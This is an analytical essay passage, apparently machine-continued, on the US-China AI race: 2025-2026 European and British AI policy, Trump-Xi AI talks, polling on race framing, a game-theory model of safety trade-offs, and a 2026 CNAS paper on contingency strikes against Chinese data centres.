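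In June 2025 Starmer promised £1 billion for computing, and his government revived the Edinburgh supercomputer with up to £750 million. Britain's low ranking was a good reason to buy computers for its scientists, who could use them whoever was ahead. The spending was harder to justify as a way to win a race, because four American companies planned to spend about 500 times Starmer's £1 billion in 2026 alone.

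In the European Union, people have more often used the fear of falling behind to argue for softer rules. In late 2023, as negotiators were finishing the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, preferring codes of conduct. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, warned that the rules could kill Mistral, a new Paris company that builds such models. He advised Mistral and owned shares in it. President Emmanuel Macron said that Europe could regulate faster than its competitors, but would then be regulating things it no longer invented.

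The final law kept binding duties, with heavier ones for the most powerful models and some exemptions for openly released models. In February 2024, two months after the political deal, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million. Some members of the European Parliament complained because they had heard Mistral described as an independent European alternative to the American companies. The investment was small and left Mistral under European control, but it showed that a company could ask for special treatment as a European champion while looking for an American partner.

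European officials then argued for public spending on AI. Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, reported to the European Commission in September 2024 that about 70% of the foundation models developed since 2017 had come from the United States. These are large models on which developers build other products. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, rejected the idea that Europe had already lost the race. She announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for very large data centres. Private investors had pledged €150 billion of the total, and the Commission planned to draw its first contributions from existing programmes. Von der Leyen compared the data centres to CERN, the civilian physics laboratory that many European countries share.

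In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European firms, including Airbus, Mistral and the chip-equipment maker ASML, called for a two-year pause in the AI Act's main duties, partly so that Europe could keep up with global competition. That November the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, by up to 16 months. It wanted to help European companies compete, but its most specific reason was that the technical standards were not ready, and companies would have needed those even if Europe had been in the lead.

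These British and European speakers were comparing published figures on computers, models and investment, which officials could check. Few alleged a secret foreign programme, and they had no need to. It was doubtful that the comparison justified relaxing AI laws, since a country may have few AI companies because capital is scarce or electricity is expensive, problems that looser laws would not fix.

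### Washington and Beijing agree to talk

On 13 September 2026, ten days before Xi Jinping arrived in Washington for a state visit, Trump was still using the race to argue against restraint. The day before, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called for AI development to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Trump blamed such warnings on "negative forces" and said that "whoever wins AI wins" (ChinaTechNews, *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead*, 2026). He also suggested that winning would help to deal with the risks (AsiaOne, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026).

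American and Chinese officials were already discussing AI. On 24 September a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue during a recent round of trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). It was the first within those talks, but the Biden administration had met Chinese officials in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the dangers of AI.

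Two days later both governments announced that the dialogue would continue. According to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the two countries would "exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They did not agree to limit AI development or allow inspections. Still, a working channel could help if one government received a false report of an AI breakthrough by the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, but quoted analysts who thought such groups could keep disputes from escalating.

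The US and Chinese governments used different names for the subject of their talks. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese State Council wrote "AI", according to the texts quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). CBS News reported that the White House said the leaders had agreed on the new term, but China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects" Trump's choice (CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026)). An American who reads only the White House text might therefore misjudge what Xi agreed to discuss.

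Trump and Xi met again for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, at a summit of Asian and Pacific countries. Afterwards, Trump spoke of joint guardrails. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that he and Xi had also discussed superintelligence, without going into what it meant. Trump told Fox News the same day that both leaders supported safety regulations and would work on reasonable rules, according to News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026). The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an agreement on military AI.

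The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi says what the two countries should do. The account includes no reply from Trump on the subject.

| Subject | American officials | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | The leaders agreed on guardrails and will work on rules | The two countries "should strengthen communication and coordination" against safety risks |
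| Human control | People must take part in military decisions that use AI | AI must always remain under human control |
| Military AI | No major operation without a human being involved | Not mentioned |
| Next step | None specified for AI | None specified for AI |

The accounts are compatible, since one side may leave an agreed point out of its summary. But only the American side has described guardrails or a military understanding, so it is hard to know whether Xi considers himself bound by either. In November 2024, by contrast, both governments recorded Xi and President Biden's agreement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

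Bessent's wording also varied. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, he first speaks of "any military decisions" and then of "major" operations. A drone that picks its own target in a small skirmish would violate the first version but perhaps not the second. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that more than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

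American officials hardly toned down their race language. In the same interview, Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He thought China was "probably many years behind" in chips. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. At the summit, Trump said the United States opposed "globalist regulation" of AI.

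Trump became somewhat more open to rules at home. In September he dismissed calls for restraint because he did not want to lose America's lead. In November, according to News Made Clear, he said he would not veto reasonable safeguards passed with Democratic support, though he objected to measures that would destroy trillions of dollars in value. His talks with Xi may have influenced him, but the Democrats had also just won both chambers of Congress.

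## What race claims do to opinion and to decisions about safety

People who warn about a race with China usually want more spending or fewer rules. Researchers can test whether the warning works by giving different texts to randomly chosen groups and comparing their answers. The main test of this kind, in June 2018, included a text about a Chinese Manhattan Project.

### The experiment of 2018

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,000 American adults through the polling firm YouGov. Everyone first read that leading analysts believed an "AI arms race" was beginning between the United States and China. A control group of 510 people read nothing else, while three other groups of about 500 people each read an additional text.

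The nationalist text reported calls for much more government investment to stay ahead of China. It quoted a leaked memo in which a senior National Security Council official wrote that China's "21st Century Manhattan Project" had put it on a path to getting there first. The war-risk text warned of accidents and automated escalation, and quoted Elon Musk on a third world war. The common-humanity text gave the same warning but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking's hope that people could create AI for the good of the world.

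| Additional text | Agreed that the US should invest more in military AI, even if this worsens the race | Agreed that the US should work hard to cooperate with China, even if it gives up some advantages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 49% |
| Nationalist | 48% | 46% |
| War risk | 46% | 50% |
| Common humanity | 50% | 51% |

The Manhattan Project text did not measurably raise support for military spending. With groups of this size, a difference of less than about six points could be due to chance, so the text may have had a small effect in either direction.

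Zhang and Dafoe also compared average scores on a scale from strong disagreement (−2) to strong agreement (+2), which can reveal smaller changes. Only the war-risk text had a clear effect, and it reduced support for military investment. The online version, the Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, reports a 27% reduction. This is probably a relative fall, since the average score among people with an opinion fell from about 0.62 to 0.43. It cannot mean percentage points, because the share who agreed fell by only three points.

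Even the control group read that a race was beginning, so the experiment measured the effect of adding a Manhattan Project to a race claim, not the effect of the claim itself. Many respondents may also have found the nationalist text unsurprising. In another part of the survey, 53% of those asked about China rated its AI research above average or the best in the world, while 46% of those asked about the United States said the same of American research.

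### Newer polls

No large randomised experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested how mentioning China changes support for AI spending, regulation or cooperation. A Gallup poll of 3,128 adults in spring 2025 comes closest. According to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025), 39% supported American development of AI weapons and 48% opposed it. Support rose to 53% if another country was developing them. The headline mentions China, but the question as Axios describes it was about "another country".

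Gallup did not randomly assign people to the two versions, and people who hear both may guess what the pollster is looking for. But the 14-point rise fits the 2018 result. Gallup compared a scenario without a rival to one with a rival, whereas everyone in the 2018 experiment had already heard about the rival. Perhaps a rival's mere existence changes opinions, and a dramatic description of its programme adds little.

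Most Americans who have a view already think China is ahead in AI. In a June survey by the Pew Research Center (2026), American adults who called China more advanced outnumbered those who named the United States by three to one, though many were unsure. Yet the best public models were American. Only 43% of Pew's respondents thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reported that 72% of 2,000 respondents rated the importance of American leadership at 6 or higher out of 10. The two surveys are compatible, because someone who picks 6 may not think American leadership is "very important".

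Voters who want America to lead in AI do not necessarily oppose rules. When Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters to choose in April 2026, a majority preferred stricter AI rules even if this might give China the lead (Swartz, 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). A year earlier, a majority had told the firm that they wanted to keep America's lead and slow China down. Another poll had a similar result, though it was paid for by a coalition of artists and writers who want protection from AI (Jones, 2026, *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*). Voters apparently want both the lead and the rules, and these polls suggest that many would give up some of the lead to get stricter rules.

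Two international surveys suggest who might be receptive to a race claim. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international AI regulation to national regulation. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, found that those who saw more risk in AI were more supportive of military AI, which surprised the researchers. This is only a correlation, and in the 2018 experiment, reading about the risks of an arms race reduced support for military AI.

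*Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* reports an informal randomised test on 42 members of a Telegram channel for readers of LessWrong, an online forum with a strong interest in AI risk. They estimated the chances of four kinds of cooperation between the United States and China, and about half first imagined being president and hearing of a Chinese breakthrough. The scenario may have made people more optimistic about cooperation, but the result is suggestive at best because each group had only about 21 people. Participants were also predicting what governments would do rather than saying what they wanted.

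Nobody seems to have run a randomised experiment on how race claims affect officials' decisions. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND role-playing exercises in which participants face a sudden AI crisis and discuss it with a simulated national security adviser. Such exercises can show which options people consider, but measuring the effect of a race claim would require a second group that faced the same decision without hearing the claim.

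Officials cite the race as a reason to accept less safety. Lawfare quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who ordered the armed forces to integrate AI into various systems, as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means that an AI system does what people want. Hegseth might have wanted to move quickly anyway, so the quotation shows how he justified the decision but not what caused it.

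### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) used game theory to study when competitors would give up safety. In its model, several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.6, its AI works as intended with probability 0.6 and causes a disaster with probability 0.4.

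A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is how much it minds losing. The value of *e* ranges from 0, where the team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by *d*. If the leader keeps safety *s* and the second team accepts defeat, the second team can expect *s*(1 − *e*). To win instead, it would have to cut its own safety to just below *s* − *d*, which would also be its chance of success. It has no reason to do this as long as

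*s* − *d* ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), or *s* ≤ *d* / *e*

The leader therefore chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by *e*, which measures how much it minds losing, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.6 and *e* = 1, it chooses 0.6. If it minded losing half as much, the formula would give 1.2, so it would choose full safety.

In this model, a race claim can reduce safety by making the lead look smaller or defeat look worse. An adviser who described China's laboratories accurately could still lower the leader's safety level from full to 0.6 by persuading it that a Chinese victory would be as bad as a disaster.

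Armstrong and colleagues did not consider false beliefs, but their formula can be extended to cover them. The table assumes two teams, *e* = 1, and a rival that knows the truth and can see how much safety the other team keeps.

| Actual lead | Lead the team believes it has | Safety it keeps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | It wins, with a 40% chance of disaster |
| 0.6 | None | 0 | It wins, and disaster is certain |
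| None | None | 0 | Both teams keep no safety, and disaster is certain |
| None | 0.6 | 0.6 | The rival keeps slightly less and wins, with a chance of disaster just over 40% |

In the model, a false claim that the rival is level raises the chance of disaster from 40% to 100%. A team that fails to recognise that its rival is level loses the race, but a disaster is less likely than if both teams had known that they were level. That result assumes that losing is never worse than a disaster, because *e* cannot exceed 1. Many advocates of racing would reject that assumption. Armstrong and colleagues mention teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory, but leave them out of the model.

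They also found that accurate information can make disaster more likely. Take two teams with *e* = 1 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1. The chance of disaster is 50% if neither team knows any capability, including its own, and 67% if both teams know both capabilities. Teams that know they are close cut their precautions. By this logic, the CIA's briefings to AI companies would encourage caution if they showed China far behind and discourage it if they showed China close.

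The exact numbers mean little outside the model, because it assumes that there is one winner, that only the winner's safety matters, and that each unit of safety reduces capability by one unit. It also assumes that nobody can steal a method, catch up later or agree to slow down. In reality some safety work also makes AI more useful, and a government can require precautions from every company it regulates.

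The formula also uses the lead over the second team, whoever that is. An American company's closest competitor is probably another American company. If the company already cuts precautions to stay ahead of that competitor, a claim about a slower Chinese laboratory might change its behavior little, unless it minds losing to China much more. The model fits race claims best when officials treat the whole United States as one team.

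### How a claim could start a race

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, warned that talk of a race could itself be dangerous because it might encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance, or increase the risk of conflict. By 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh was calling a race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become a self-fulfilling prophecy, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

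A false claim that China is racing to build AGI could become true if American officials believe it and start a programme to keep up. Chinese officials might then conclude that America wants to dominate them and start a programme of their own.

This works best if both countries would rather avoid a race. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that superintelligence creates a trust dilemma instead of a prisoner's dilemma like the one in OpenAI's countries plan. In a trust dilemma, each side would prefer to hold back if confident the other would too.

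Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country gets a payoff of 3 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while the other races. If it thinks the other will hold back with probability *p*, it can expect 3*p* from holding back and 1 + *p* from racing, so it should hold back if *p* is above 50%. A claim that lowers *p* from 70% to 40% would start a race even though both countries prefer not to have one.

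The evidence that American race talk has affected China in this way is thin. Transformer reports that Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens by describing a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails, which is the effect Ó hÉigeartaigh's theory predicts. But this is one person's remark, and the article does not independently confirm the theory, because its author is writing a paper with Ó hÉigeartaigh.

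American progress can also alarm China without any race talk, as AlphaGo did in 2016. In *ChatGPT as a security threat*, Zeng (2025) found that ChatGPT's success made Chinese officials anxious about falling behind, but also about threats to the party's ideology and hold on power. They responded partly by regulating generative AI, so even a real American lead did not simply push China to go faster. Qian traced the wording of China's 2026 promise to explore AGI back to Chinese scientists who had been asking for such research for years, so the promise may not have been a response to American race talk.

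### The danger of ignoring a real rival

Leopold Aschenbrenner makes the opposite case in "The Free World Must Prevail," a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He argues that superintelligence will bring a decisive economic and military advantage and that China is still in contention. If he is right, officials who dismiss a real Chinese effort could suffer a permanent loss. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a group of democracies to develop AI quickly and restrict their rivals' access to chips. They could then offer other countries a share of the benefits.

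The model partly supports this view. A leader with a lead of 0.6 can keep three times as much safety as one with a lead of 0.2, so controls that slow China could give American developers more time for precautions. But developers have to use that time, and a bigger lead will not make anyone more careful if officials try to protect every month of it, as Hegseth's remark suggests he might.

To compare the two mistakes, suppose an official thinks a rival is racing with probability *p*. Responding to a race that does not exist costs *F*. Failing to respond to a real one costs *M*. Responding is worthwhile if

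*pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*

In the earlier invented example, the analyst put the chance of a secret AGI programme at 3.2% after an empty search. At that probability, *M* would have to be about 30 times *F* to justify the response. Better intelligence or stronger security at American laboratories could easily pass this test because little would be lost if the claim were false. A crash programme would cost far more money, and it could also lead developers to give up some safety or provoke a race.

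Katzke and Futerman argue that if AGI is extremely powerful, *F* is enormous as well as *M*. If superintelligence could give one country a decisive military advantage, then rushing to build it could cause a war between great powers or a loss of control over the AI. They add that a race could undermine liberal democracy, which Aschenbrenner wants to protect. People who think AGI is extremely powerful often assume that the size of *M* alone settles the matter. Someone who thinks AGI will be more like electricity should expect both mistakes to do less harm.

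Some precautions would help whether or not China is racing. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI ecosystem more resilient without disrupting American progress, an approach inspired by what stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. A country whose nuclear forces could survive an attack had less reason to launch them at the first warning. Similarly, a country that expected to cope with a rival's AGI would have less reason to panic at a report that the rival was close to building it.

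### The proposal to prepare for strikes

In an August 2026 paper for CNAS on superpowers and AGI, Jacob Stokes, who had worked on national security in the Obama administration, recommended that officials rehearse how they might block a Chinese AGI programme and at what point they would act. He assumed for the paper that AGI was imminent or already existed, but did not predict this.

The options included sabotage, cyberattacks and military strikes. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the paper as saying that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions". At an online event on 3 September, Stokes said that the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and others should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such actions. According to an article from the Chinese news site Guancha, the options also included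 preventive strikes before China had AGI.

The French article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama* quotes Stokes's warning that strikes would be the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war. He did not call for an immediate attack. Planning for an option can also reveal why it would fail. Still, an attack would make sense only if several things were true at once.

| What would have to be true | What is known |
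|---|---|
| China is about to reach AGI first | American models lead by months, though Stokes worries about a surprise Chinese breakthrough in fields such as robotics |
| American agencies would find out in time | CNAS warns that AGI may not arrive as a distinct, observable event |
| Chinese AGI would be worse than the likely war | CNAS doubts that AGI would automatically bring geopolitical dominance |
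| Bombing would stop the programme | The agencies would have to find every important site, and developers can keep copies of a model elsewhere |
| No safer measure would work | Stokes thinks sabotage by cyberattack might not provoke large-scale retaliation |

An adviser who was 80% sure of each statement, given that the ones before it were true, would be only 33% sure that all five were true. The second is especially hard to verify, because satellite images of a data centre would not show how close its owners were to AGI. The United States went to war in Iraq partly because of claims about mobile laboratories that did not exist, and a similar mistake about China would mean attacking a country with nuclear weapons.

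Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the sabotage argument from *Superintelligence Strategy* into separate claims. This is useful because an official who accepts that China wants AGI may not notice how many other claims must also be true to justify an attack.

William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Washington nonprofit Project on Government Oversight, called it extremely reckless to strike data centres because of how China might use them in future. Guancha quoted him under a headline about an American think tank proposing to attack Chinese data centres. The article acknowledged that a think tank's paper is not government policy, but argued that discussing such strikes openly poisons the atmosphere.

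The two governments announced further AI talks later that month despite the paper. But the paper gives Chinese officials a reason to disperse or hide their data centres, which would make it harder for American agencies to learn whether China was building AGI.
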